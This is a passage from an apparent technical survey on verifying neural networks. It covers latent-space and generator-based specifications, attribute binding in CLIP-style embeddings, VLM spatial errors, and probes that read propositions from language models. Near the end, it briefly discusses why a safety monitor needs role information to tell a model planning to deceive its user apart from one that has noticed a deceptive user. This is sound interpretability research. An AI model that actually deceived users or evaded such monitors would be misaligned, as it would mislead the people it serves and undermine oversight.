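Real coordinates are correlated, which usually raises this figure. The RIVAL10 boxes had 512 coordinates each, and some boxes came from far fewer than 1,000 images.

Discarding the unreachable counterexamples would require deciding whether any input produces a given vector. That means analysing the encoder, which working in latent space was meant to avoid.

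### Boxes around sentences

The gaps are unavoidable with language because sentences are discrete and most vectors between two sentences correspond to no sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied classifiers that should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. They took a question such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", generated variants with typos or different wording, and drew a box around the resulting vectors. They call the mismatch between such regions and actual sentences the "embedding gap", a term that has a different meaning in Vehicle.

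They measure a set of regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$ in two ways. Verifiability is the share of the regions for which the verifier succeeds. Generalisability is the share of new sentences with the right meaning that fall inside a region. If $V$ is the set of those sentences' vectors, it equals

$$\frac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|V|}.$$

For cubes of a fixed size around single sentences, a verifier could prove the property for more cubes when the cubes contained fewer unseen sentences. In the extreme case, it could prove the property for every cube, but no cube contained an unseen sentence. Boxes around variants of a sentence did better on both measures, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Exact convex hulls took too much computation, and inner approximations that took less were so small that they contained almost no sentences.

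A region can also contain sentences that belong to another class. When a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity, so if a box includes it, the classifier must mislabel it for the proof to succeed. Casadio and colleagues therefore shrink a box until it excludes all the known sentences of the other class, making each cut along the dimension that loses the fewest wanted sentences.

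The 2026 verification contest included 1,080 boxes of this kind, for classifiers with only 128 hidden neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools settled all of them, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, so verification is feasible at this size. It is still unclear how many of the 662 counterexample vectors correspond to something a user could type.

### Generative models as scopes

A generative model works in the opposite direction. Its decoder $G$ turns a short list of variables $z$ into a picture, and the verifier analyses the decoder and the tested network as one:

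$$\text{for all } z \in Z:\quad Q\big(f(G(z))\big).$$

Every vector in $Z$ now produces a picture, so a person can look at each counterexample. Some of the variables may also represent meaningful properties, such as the brightness of the scene or the angle of an object.

The proof covers the pictures that $G$ produces from $Z$. With eight variables, these form an eight-dimensional surface at most, and a real photograph with thousands of pixels will almost never lie exactly on it. Covering photographs therefore requires a margin. If every photograph of interest is within a distance $\beta$ of some generated picture, it is enough to prove

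$$\text{for all } z \in Z \text{ and all } e \text{ with } \|e\| \le \beta:\quad Q\big(f(G(z) + e)\big).$$

This is harder, because it adds a robustness problem around each generated picture. The studies below leave the margin out.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained one generative model for each kind of change, such as fog or rotation. For an image $x$, the scope is

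$$S(x) = \{\, G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \|z\| \le \delta \,\},$$

where the networks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give the mean and standard deviation of the latent variables for that image. They took 100 correctly classified images for each change and counted how many they could prove robust:

| Change | Images | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Small colour photographs | 100 | 99 | 94 |
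| Brightness | Small colour photographs | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog | Small colour photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Scale | Handwritten digits | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Rotation | Handwritten digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear | Handwritten digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |

Robustness to blur and brightness was easy to prove, but robustness to changes that move or stretch shapes soon became unprovable. The ranges are also modest. Since $\delta$ counts standard deviations, $\delta = 0.1$ covers about 8% of a normal distribution with a single latent variable and $\delta = 0.5$ covers about 38%. Additional variables reduce these shares. A proof of robustness to fog therefore covers only fog close to the average for that image. On digits at $\delta = 0.1$, the certified share rose from 62.4% with ordinary training to 86.6% when the classifier was also trained on generated variations.

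Verifiers now routinely solve such problems at this scale. The 2026 contest had 72 problems about shear on handwritten digits, and Ladner and colleagues report that six tools solved all of them, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8.

### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

Large decoders make sharper pictures but slow the proof down. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), Hanspal and Lomuscio kept the decoder out of the verifier. They split the tested network into early layers and a task head, and attached an invertible layer to the output of the early layers. They trained this layer, whose output is the latent space, together with a decoder so that nearby latent vectors correspond to similar pictures. The verifier runs a latent set backwards through the invertible layer and then forwards through the task head. During verification,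 the decoder is used only to turn a counterexample into a picture.

They defined three kinds of latent set. A segment is the straight line between the latent vectors of two images, for example a face and its mirror image. An axis changes one latent variable that they had trained to represent a specific feature, such as rotation. A region lets every latent variable change by up to $\epsilon$.

One experiment used a small network that classifies faces by gender and 100 segments, each between an image and its flipped version. When the proof included a decoder as deep as ResNet18, the verifier proved none of the segments and left 58 undecided after about 800 seconds each. With a tiny decoder, it proved 61, at about 7 seconds each. The new method proved between 88 and 99, depending on where the network was split, in 0.4 to 2.7 seconds. For ResNet18 classifiers of traffic signs, it proved at least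 94 of every 100 segments.

Much of this speed comes from returning to a proof over a latent region, which has the problems described above and can again include vectors that no input produces. On faces, 34% of the counterexamples still fooled the network after decoding, compared with 70% on clothing and 85% on traffic signs. A short search nearby raised these figures to 100%, 96% and 92%, so most of the false alarms were close to real failures.

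The larger problem is that a proof about a segment covers only images whose vectors lie exactly on it. Hanspal and Lomuscio rendered objects in intermediate poses and measured how far their vectors were from the segment. The distances were mostly small compared with those in an untrained latent space, but not zero. Proofs about regions would allow for such deviations, but with 32 latent variables the method verified fewer than 10% of regions even at $\epsilon = 0.01$, while the pictures that illustrate visible variation in faces used 0.1 and 0.3.

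### A driving controller in 2025

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) included the decoder in the proof but kept the latent space very small. They compressed simulated road pictures of 80 by 64 pixels into eight variables, grouped the latent vectors by steering action, and drew a slightly enlarged convex hull around samples from each group. They then checked five properties, such as that the controller never steers left in the right-turn region. On unaltered pictures, the verifier proved all five for both controllers, each in under a second. Some properties failed when they included pictures with altered brightness or motion blur. For example, the larger controller failed two of the five when brightness ranged from 50 to 150% of the original.

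These results cover only some right turns. The samples come from within two standard deviations of each group's mean. In eight dimensions, only about 14% of a normal distribution lies that close to its mean, if the standard deviation is that of a single coordinate. Extending the results from generated to real pictures requires assuming that the controller's output barely changes when the decoder's reconstruction replaces the original picture. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1%, which one can measure on recorded pictures but not on future ones.

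The pictures are supposed to be labeled with the actions of the simulator's autopilot, but the formal definition groups them by the controller's own output. A picture of a left bend therefore belongs to the right-turn group if the controller wrongly steers right on it. The property would then be nearly circular, and the proof would add only that the controller steers the same way on the generated pictures in between.

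### Does the guarantee end where the generator does?

If a generator has learned to produce only light fog, a proof based on it can't cover dense fog. Leaving out dense fog also makes the property easier to prove, as a poor concept map does. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that if a decoder fails to reproduce an attribute's variations, verification may wrongly suggest that the network is insensitive to that attribute.

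Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They reply that a failed proof comes with a counterexample image, which a person can inspect to tell whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps with debugging, but not when the proof succeeds, because then there is no counterexample to inspect.

The scope is explicit, so anyone can test it. Testers can collect real photographs of fog that were not used in training and check how many lie within $\beta$ of a picture the generator produces from $Z$. If the proof includes that margin, the classifier is right on at least the fraction of photographs that the scope covers. This is the same kind of bound as for a specification network.

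If 1,000 randomly chosen photographs all fall within the scope, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 0.3% of such photographs. They can't test a scope of "all realistic images" this way, because the phrase doesn't define a set to check the photographs against.

As with a specification network, the testers could have tested the classifier directly on the same photographs, so the generator adds little evidence about average reliability. The proof is more useful for rare failures, because it rules out an error under an unusual combination of fog and lighting that 1,000 photographs would probably not include.

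### Scopes that vary a relation

Fog, brightness and blur affect the whole picture, but the braking rule depends on where objects are, which a few scopes vary. In one benchmark from the 2026 contest, a generator produces the camera picture from the distance $d$ to the vehicle ahead and four variables for the surroundings. Because the distance is an input to the generator, "the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres" can be written without a probe or caption as $d \le 10$, an input constraint that any verifier accepts.

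This works only if the generated pictures show the requested distance, which the benchmark checks. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples among 21 problems, even though each problem covers only a small range of distances and the pictures are at most 64 pixels wide. A counterexample doesn't show which of the two networks is wrong.

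Another benchmark concerns an aircraft on a taxiway. The generator's inputs include the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. The property is that the steering network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. If this holds, engineers can use the formula in place of the network when they analyse the aircraft's path. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

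A third benchmark, MetaRoom, moves a camera through scanned rooms and needs no learned generator. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The verifier receives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, so the proof again covers pictures that no camera position produces.

All these scopes vary the position of the camera, or of the vehicle that carries it, relative to something else, but none moves two objects in the scene independently. To cover "a pedestrian is in front of the van", a generator would need separate distances for the pedestrian ($d_p$) and the van ($d_v$), and the relation would become $d_p < d_v$. This condition is easy to write, but the generator would be harder to train because it must draw the pedestrian partly covering the van when in front of it and disappearing when behind it. The proof would probably be hard too, given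 how quickly Wu and colleagues' proofs failed once shapes moved.

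## Whether a shared image-text embedding can represent relations

If a generator had separate distances for the pedestrian and the van, the verifier would receive their relation as an input. Otherwise, the relation has to come from a latent vector, such as those Con_spec compares with CLIP's caption vectors. The caption "a pedestrian in front of a van" is useful for this only if its vector differs in the right way from the vector of "a van in front of a pedestrian". This depends on how the embedding combines the parts of a scene.

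### Adding concepts and multiplying them

Let $r$ and $b$ be vectors for red and blue, and $c$ and $s$ vectors for cube and sphere. Suppose an embedding simply adds them. A red cube next to a blue sphere then has the vector

$$z = r + c + b + s.$$

If an embedding $z$ is the sum of its concept vectors, a red cube next to a blue sphere and a blue cube next to a red sphere both have the vector $b + c + r + s$. Any probe, network or logical formula that receives only $z$ therefore gives the same answer for both scenes. In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) proves a related result for models like CLIP, which encode images and text separately. If the text vector depends only on which words occur, the correct caption and the swapped one get exactly equal scores, whatever the image encoder, the number of dimensions or the training. The vectors for "pedestrian", "in front of" and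 "van" also have the same sum whether the pedestrian is in front of the van or the van is in front of the pedestrian.

Multiplying each colour with its shape before adding solves the problem. The tensor product of $r$ and $c$ is the matrix $rc^\top$, which contains every entry of $r$ times every entry of $c$. The two scenes become

$$Z_1 = rc^\top + bs^\top \quad\text{and}\quad Z_2 = bc^\top + rs^\top,$$

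and their difference is $(r-b)(c-s)^\top$, which is zero only if the colours or the shapes have equal vectors. To test for a red cube, compute $r^\top Z c$. If the colours are at right angles to each other, the shapes are too, and all four vectors have length 1, the result is 1 for the first scene and 0 for the second. Such a test is called bilinear because it is linear in $r$ and linear in $c$. For the relation "in front of", vectors for "front" and "behind" can take the place of the colours, and vectors for "pedestrian" and "van" the place of the shapes.

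If each vector has 512 entries, the matrix has 262,144. Lo analyses a smaller version that multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the result is the same size as each of them. When the vectors are made of random plus and minus ones, the correct caption scores about $2/k$ higher than the swapped one for a scene with $k$ objects. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, the difference was 0.9995 for two objects and 0.2493 for eight.

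This version binds attributes to objects but no longer shows which objects are present. The product of "red" and "cube" is almost at right angles to "cube", so the scene vector scores no higher with "cube" than with an absent object. Lo fixes this by adding the plain object vector to each product, so the scene vector shows which objects are present while the products still show which attributes belong to them.

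### When the linear program is lost

If $r$ and $c$ are fixed, $r^\top Z c$ is just a weighted sum of the entries of $Z$, so the verifier can still use a linear program. It can't when both vectors are unknown. Suppose a network keeps one vector $p$ for the pedestrian and another, $v$, for the van, and a relation holds when

$$p^\top W v > 0$$

for some learned matrix $W$. The verifier has to search over $p$ and $v$ together, and the constraint multiplies their entries. Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general.

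Restricting the verifier to matrices that a scene could produce also introduces products of unknowns, because $Z$ must then be a sum of products of unknown colours and shapes. Without this restriction, the problem stays linear, but the verifier may return counterexamples that match no scene.

A standard workaround replaces each product $w = xy$ with linear bounds. For $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, these are

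$$\max(0,\ x+y-1) \;\le\; w \;\le\; \min(x, y),$$

which happen to be the Łukasiewicz and Gödel formulas for "and". At $x = y = 0.5$ they allow any $w$ from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. The solver has to split the ranges and repeat the calculation until the bounds are tight enough, much as it does for ReLUs.

### Can cosine similarity carry the logic?

*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) proves that no CLIP-like model can respect basic descriptions, negation, disjunction and conjunction together. Here "respect" means that a true description must have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the image, and a false one exactly $-1$.

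A shared embedding cannot always point an image in the same direction as captions that are true of it and in the opposite direction from captions that are false of it, even if no caption uses conjunction. The caption "a cat or a dog" is true of both a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, so both photographs must point in the same direction as the caption, and therefore as each other. "A cat" is true of the first photograph and false of the second, so it would have to point both in that direction and in the opposite one.

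Brody leaves open what happens if a cosine of $1 - \varepsilon$ is good enough, but the same example gives part of the answer. Suppose every angle may be off by up to $\theta$. "A cat" is then within $\theta$ of the cat photograph, which is within $\theta$ of "a cat or a dog", which is within $\theta$ of the dog photograph. So "a cat" is at most $3\theta$ from the dog photograph, but it should be at least $180^\circ - \theta$ away. The two bounds contradict each other for any $\theta$ below 45°, which means any cosine threshold above about 0.71.

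In practice, users of CLIP check which of several captions scores highest instead of applying such a threshold. The proof doesn't rule out that "a cat" scores higher than "not a cat" on every cat photograph and lower on every other photograph. For a finite set of photographs with linearly independent vectors, caption vectors that achieve this always exist, because a half-space can separate any group of such vectors from the rest.

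Verification is harder because it covers a continuous region. If "pedestrian" and "something in front" each define a half-space, the vectors that satisfy both form a wedge, which a single caption comparison can't reproduce. Brody suggests using CLIP only for basic categories and combining the results with a separate logical system, as Con_spec does. This handles "and", "or" and "not" but does not provide binding.

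### Does recognising objects rule out binding?

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song et al., 2025) lists conditions that an ideal embedding should meet and argues that an embedding that meets the first, describing basic image content, can't also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. It concludes that retraining or re-projecting CLIP can't fix this as long as CLIP represents each image and text as a single unit vector.

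Their first condition requires an image of a cube and a sphere to score higher with "cube" and with "sphere" than with any absent object. From this they derive that the image's vector must be the normalised sum of the vectors for a cube alone and a sphere alone. They write $i(x)$ for the vector of an image of object $x$ and look for the unit vector $z$ that maximises

$$z \cdot \Big( i(x) + i(y) - \sum_{k \ne x, y} i(k) \Big) \;=\; z \cdot \Big( 2\,i(x) + 2\,i(y) - \sum_{\text{all } k} i(k) \Big).$$

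If the sum over all objects is about zero, the best $z$ points along $i(x) + i(y)$.

The sum is unlikely to be zero. Kang and colleagues justify the assumption by the symmetry of random vectors in high dimensions, but that symmetry only makes the average small. The sum of 500 random unit vectors has a length of about 22, while $2\,i(x) + 2\,i(y)$ has a length of about 2.8. Evenly spaced vectors do sum to exactly zero, and Kang and colleagues use such an arrangement in their argument about negation, but CLIP's image vectors are far from evenly spaced because they lie in a cone.

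Even with a zero sum, the condition doesn't require the maximum. It only requires present objects to outscore absent ones, which many vectors achieve. Consider an embedding with one coordinate each for cube, sphere and cone, plus a spare one. Let the two ways of pairing the colours with the shapes be

$$(1,\ 1,\ 0,\ h) \quad\text{and}\quad (1,\ 1,\ 0,\ -h)$$

before normalisation. In both, cube and sphere outscore cone. At $h = 0.5$ their cosine similarity is 0.78, so if each caption has the same vector as its image, the correct caption wins with 1 against 0.78. A smaller $h$ keeps the two scenes closer together and still separates them.

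The second step concerns attributes. Kang and colleagues assume that giving object $x$ the attribute $a$ moves its vector straight towards the text vector $t(a)$:

$$i(x_a) = (1 - \delta)\, i(x) + p\, t(a).$$

They choose two objects that are equally similar to the attribute's text, such as a car and a ball for "red", so that $p$ is the same for both. Adding the two objects' vectors then gives the same total whichever one is red, so binding is lost. This argument repeats the additive derivation and assumes additivity. Their condition requires only that a red car be closer to "red" than a car of another colour is, so the vector could also move in a direction specific to red cars, as it does in Lo's products.

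Kang and colleagues call the assumption strong and test it by adding random noise to the vectors. The two pairings then have a cosine similarity of approximately 1. But Kang and colleagues' binding condition only requires a similarity below 1, so tiny differences satisfy it. Random noise is also a poor substitute for a component that a network could learn and reproduce for every red car.

The argument about spatial relations compares three images. The first shares the objects' location in the frame with the second and the relation between the objects with the third, so it should resemble both. The training objective pushes each image towards every caption that fits and equally strongly away from every caption that doesn't. The second and third images fit opposite captions, so they get opposite vectors, and the first can't resemble both. The conflict disappears if a wrong location or relation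 is at right angles to the correct one instead of opposite. With separate directions for location and relation, where $L$ and $R$ are the first image's location and relation and $L'$ and $R'$ are the alternatives, the vectors $L + R$, $L + R'$ and $L' + R$ have the required similarities.

The negation argument relies on the same kind of extreme choice. It makes "not a chair" the exact opposite of "chair", so that "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are no more similar than "chair" and "penguin". But suppose every negated caption also contains a shared direction $n$:

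$$t(\neg x) = \frac{n - t(x)}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If $n$ and the object vectors are all orthogonal to one another, the similarity is 0.5 between two negated captions, 0 between two ordinary captions, and $-0.71$ between a caption and its own negation. These values meet all three of Kang and colleagues' conditions on negation.

Lo proves that binding is possible in general. In $N$ dimensions, some arrangement of vectors ranks present objects above absent ones and correct captions above incorrect ones, in all scenes with up to $N/2$ objects, which is 256 for CLIP's 512 dimensions. The proof doesn't cover spatial relations or negation, but it shows that recognising objects and binding them conflict only under a further assumption, such as additivity. Whether a real model is additive has to be measured.

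### What the benchmarks show

Kang and colleagues' measurements hold up better than their proof. In 2025 they tested two versions of CLIP and several related models, all by cosine similarity:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Dense similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind | Colours and shapes | 25.0% | 22.2% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| VG-Attribution | Attributes in photographs | 50.0% | 61.3% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
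| WhatsUp | Spatial relations | 25.0% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| COCO-QA, spatial | Locations and relations | 50.0% | 47.0% | 48.9% | 72.4% |
| NegBench, COCO | Negation | 25.0% | 39.2% | 41.5% | 48.6% |

Two other models, SigLIP and BLIP, scored 13.3% and 11.1% on CLEVR-bind, well below guessing.

The last column gives results for Kang and colleagues' own method, which is built on ViT-B/16. The method keeps a vector for each of 197 image positions and up to 30 pieces of text, rather than one for the whole picture and one for the whole sentence. A dense cosine similarity map records how similar each position is to each piece of text. Words such as "left of" have no visible counterpart, so the method replaces their rows in the map with fixed random patterns that mark where the words occur. A small network with two convolutional layers then turns the map into a score. Kang and colleagues trained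 the network on about 20,000 examples, including captions with swapped attributes or reversed relations.

Kang and colleagues compared the alternatives on WhatsUp, using artificial training images. The dense maps reached 62.6%, or 48.6% without the fixed patterns. Fine-tuned CLIP reached 25.5%, and a learned scorer that received only CLIP's two ordinary vectors reached 25.4%. Kang and colleagues take the two low scores as confirmation that the single vectors are inadequate. But a small transformer that received the full dense maps reached only 29.4%. The maps clearly contain the information, so a scorer can fail because of how it learns.

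Using the maps in a proof would take a lot of computation. The verifier would have to handle 197 vectors instead of one and analyse the scoring network too. The cosines also no longer reduce to linear inequalities, because each image position has a vector of a different length. The method also lowered ordinary classification accuracy on a set of flower photographs from 67.7% to 43.7%.

### Binding within images and within text

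All these tests compare an image with a sentence, so a failure doesn't show whether either vector lacks the binding. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested the two vectors separately. For each kind of object, such as "cube", they trained a linear probe to read its colour from CLIP's vector for a two-object scene. For scenes of simple shapes with eight possible colours, the probes were 96% accurate on image vectors and 100% accurate on text vectors. Given the same kind of image, CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one 56% of the time.

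The 12% expected from random guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline, because a probe that knew both colours in the scene, but not which object had which, could guess right half the time. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects, and probes on these reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP's vectors also exceed this control, so the vectors contain binding information, though the margin for text is smaller than it appears from the raw figures.

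Koishigarina and colleagues then learned a single matrix to apply to the text vectors, leaving CLIP unchanged. Accuracy at choosing the correct caption for test images rose from 58% to 95%. At least for colours and shapes, this contradicts Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projection can't help. The evidence on relations is less direct. On a test that swaps the two participants of a relation in photograph captions, a matrix trained on ordinary photographs raised accuracy from 63% to 82%. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark designed so that the wrong captions also sound sensible, the score for swaps rose from 62% to 74%.

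*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) explains how CLIP's vectors store which attributes belong to which object. For two-object scenes, a sum of two object vectors accounts for 90 to 92% of the variation in CLIP's text vectors and 75 to 84% in its image vectors. Such a sum can represent the pairings because the vector for "red cube" need not equal "red" plus "cube". But sums of single-concept vectors already account for about 84% of the variation in the text vectors, so the part that distinguishes one pairing from another is small.

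That part also follows no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations left out of training. Probes could usually recover the individual concepts from the predicted image vectors, but they identified the right objects in at most 20% of cases. CLIP seems to store each combination separately, so its image and text encoders are unlikely to produce matching vectors for a new one.

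The architecture doesn't prevent models from learning binding. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformer encoders from scratch on artificial scenes. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects was below chance when training covered 30% of the possibilities and nearly perfect when it covered 40%. The models also recognised single concepts, and those that generalised best had vectors that most resembled products of concepts. The scenes contained at most two objects, and most experiments used lists of symbols instead of pictures, so the results don't show how much data real photographs would require.

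Ordinary training does little to teach CLIP binding, because the words alone are almost always enough to pick out the right caption. Lo proves that learning binding can lower a model's loss by at most roughly $\log 2$ times the share of wrong captions that contain the same words as the right one. If that share is one in a thousand, the reduction is at most about 0.0007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing between two captions. Systematically reversing the binding gives a loss only slightly higher than ignoring it, which may be why some models score below chance.

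Newer text encoders have the same weakness. In August 2026 Lo measured 18 of them, including SigLIP2, on pairs of captions that differ only in which of two objects has which colour. The average distance between the two captions' vectors ranged from 0.20 to 0.32, and the correct caption's similarity to the image can't exceed the wrong caption's by more than this distance. For CLIP ViT-B/32 the distance was 0.24, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between the captions.

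Caption vectors are therefore a poor source of relational predicates for a verifier, and probes on the image vector are better. With a linear probe for "the cube is red", the check remains a linear program. But someone has to label training images for every such predicate, and "the colour of the cube" has no clear meaning in a scene with two cubes. The accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' image probes also fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. There is little evidence that a single vector contains a relation an engineer might need on a busy street, such as "this pedestrian is in front of that van".

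### Generative models and three-dimensional relations

Generative VLMs, which answer questions about pictures in words, avoid the single vector by passing many image vectors to a language model, but they still make systematic mistakes about space. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested them on statements about rendered scenes of coloured shapes standing on the ground. The statements cover five relations: closer, taller, touching, between, and whether an object would fit through a gap. For half of them, a simple cue in the flat picture suggests the wrong answer. In one scene, a cube is 132 pixels wide and a gap only 60, because the cube is nearer the camera. On the ground, the gap measures 1.85 units and the cube 1.12, so the cube fits. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it doesn't.

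| Model, at low reasoning effort | Accuracy | Drop when the cue misleads, all relations | Drop for "fits" | Accuracy given ground coordinates and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 21 points | 32 points | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 35 points | 65 points | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | 25 points | 45 points | 99.5% |

These results are for scenes of medium difficulty. Dan cautions that the misleading cases of "between" and "touching" are also harder for other reasons. Without these two relations, the drops are 12, 27 and 21 points. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's accuracy on misleading "fits" statements rose from 33% to 57%, so more reasoning helps but doesn't remove the problem. The three models also lost 10 to 22 points on photographs where the object lower in the frame is farther away.

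The last column of the table shows that the models can apply the relations almost perfectly once they have the objects' positions. Their errors come from extracting those positions from the picture. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises a different failure, in which a model describes the evidence correctly but does not base its answer on it. The paper prompts five VLMs to identify the objects and their layout before judging a spatial statement. On 100 statements, Gemini-3.1-Pro improved by 43 points and the other four did not improve. If a VLM serves as the concept representation map, the meaning of "in front of" therefore depends partly on how the prompt is worded.

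Such a map is also far beyond current verifiers. The smaller of two open models that Dan examined, Qwen3-VL-4B, has about 4 billion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification contest. A proof would have to start from the model's internal vectors, and Dan's results for those vectors are more encouraging. In both open models, a linear probe could read each object's position on the ground about as well as a probe that received exact pixel measurements. But when the same models had to draw the scene from above, their drawings kept only 25 to 31% of the true depth relative to width.

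If one probe direction $a$ reads depth from the vector of any object, "the pedestrian is in front of the van" becomes

$$a \cdot z_p < a \cdot z_v,$$

where $z_p$ and $z_v$ are the two objects' vectors. This is linear even when both vectors are unknown, because it compares two readings instead of multiplying them. But Dan's probes receive vectors averaged over the image area that each object occupies, so something else must first find the pedestrian and the van.

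## How language models encode who did what to whom

If the two parties in "The model plans to deceive the user" trade places, the new sentence has the same concepts as the old one, but now the user is the deceiver. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, use these two sentences to explain what a safety monitor would have to detect inside a language model. A monitor that lists only the active concepts would return "model, user, plan, deceive" for both, so it couldn't distinguish a deceptive model from one that has noticed a deceptive user.

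Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about negation. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers concludes that we need to know which propositions a model represents and its attitude to each one, such as whether it believes a war has happened or has war as a goal.

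Language models keep a separate vector, called the residual stream, for every token (a word or part of a word), whereas CLIP returns one vector for the whole input. At first this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer then adds information, some of it from other tokens, until the model can compute the next token from the result. Most current language models process text from left to right, so in "The model plans to deceive the user" the vector at "model" can't contain information from the word "deceive". A probe for the role of "model" in this sentence has to use the vector at a later token.

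### Early probes for propositions

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for propositions such as contains(chest, key) in two early language models, BART and T5. Their texts came from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. When the player picks up the key, contains(chest, key) becomes false, even if no sentence mentions that the chest is now empty.

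The probe tested a proposition about the chest and the key with a bilinear classifier. The classifier compared the average of the model's vectors at the mentions of the two objects with the model's representation of a short sentence stating the proposition, and returned "true", "false" or "unknown". For T5, the probe got every proposition about an entity or pair of entities right in 96.9% of cases, but a baseline that always guessed the most frequent state already reached 81.8%. The probe recovered the complete state of the game in 53.8% of cases, against 1.8% for the baseline.

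The probe recovered all the properties in a text, such as locked(door), 98.5% of the time, but all the relations only 54.4% of the time. The test also provides little evidence about whether the model encodes roles. Chests contain keys and never the reverse, so a probe can get the order right from the kinds of object alone.

Li and colleagues tested whether T5 uses the information that a probe can read from its vectors. They used texts about beakers of coloured liquid. In one text someone empties the first beaker, and in another someone empties the second. They copied the vectors for the second beaker from the second text into the first text, which should make the model treat both beakers as empty. The share of T5's continuations that fitted two empty beakers rose to 75.4%, from 37.9% and 29.1% for the unmodified texts. T5 therefore uses these vectors, at least for the contents of a single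 beaker. Li and colleagues didn't run this test on relations between two objects.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions instead of with probes. Its results were less encouraging than those from 2021 and suggested that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

### Binding vectors

Suppose a model processes "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." To answer a question about Bob, it must connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which it adds to the vectors of both members:

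$$z_{\text{Alice}} = f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad z_{\text{France}} = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0),$$

$$z_{\text{Bob}} = f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1), \qquad z_{\text{Thailand}} = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1).$$

The $f$ terms encode the words, and the $b$ terms are binding vectors. To find where Bob lives, the model selects the country whose binding vector has the same label as Bob's.

This makes a prediction that one can test. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ by averaging over 500 samples with different names and countries, so that the content of the words cancelled out. They then added the difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now connect Alice with Thailand. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the original answer:

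| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Between both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairs, as expected. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The model also kept almost all of its original answers when the researchers changed its position information as if the two people had switched places in the text.

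The labels are not specific to countries. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the binding vectors with vectors estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with vectors from the original task and 31% with random ones. It was 80% with vectors from a task about fruit, 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with vectors from a task with longer biographical descriptions. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering format in which the model used another mechanism, so binding vectors are common but not universal.

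### Propositional probes

Binding vectors make it possible to extract whole propositions. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) did this with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The texts described two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

The method first applies four linear probes to every token, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction per value, such as "Peru", and picks the value with the largest dot product, or none if all are below a threshold. The method then matches each country, occupation and food with the name that has the highest binding similarity:

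$$d(z_s, z_t) = z_s^\top M z_t.$$

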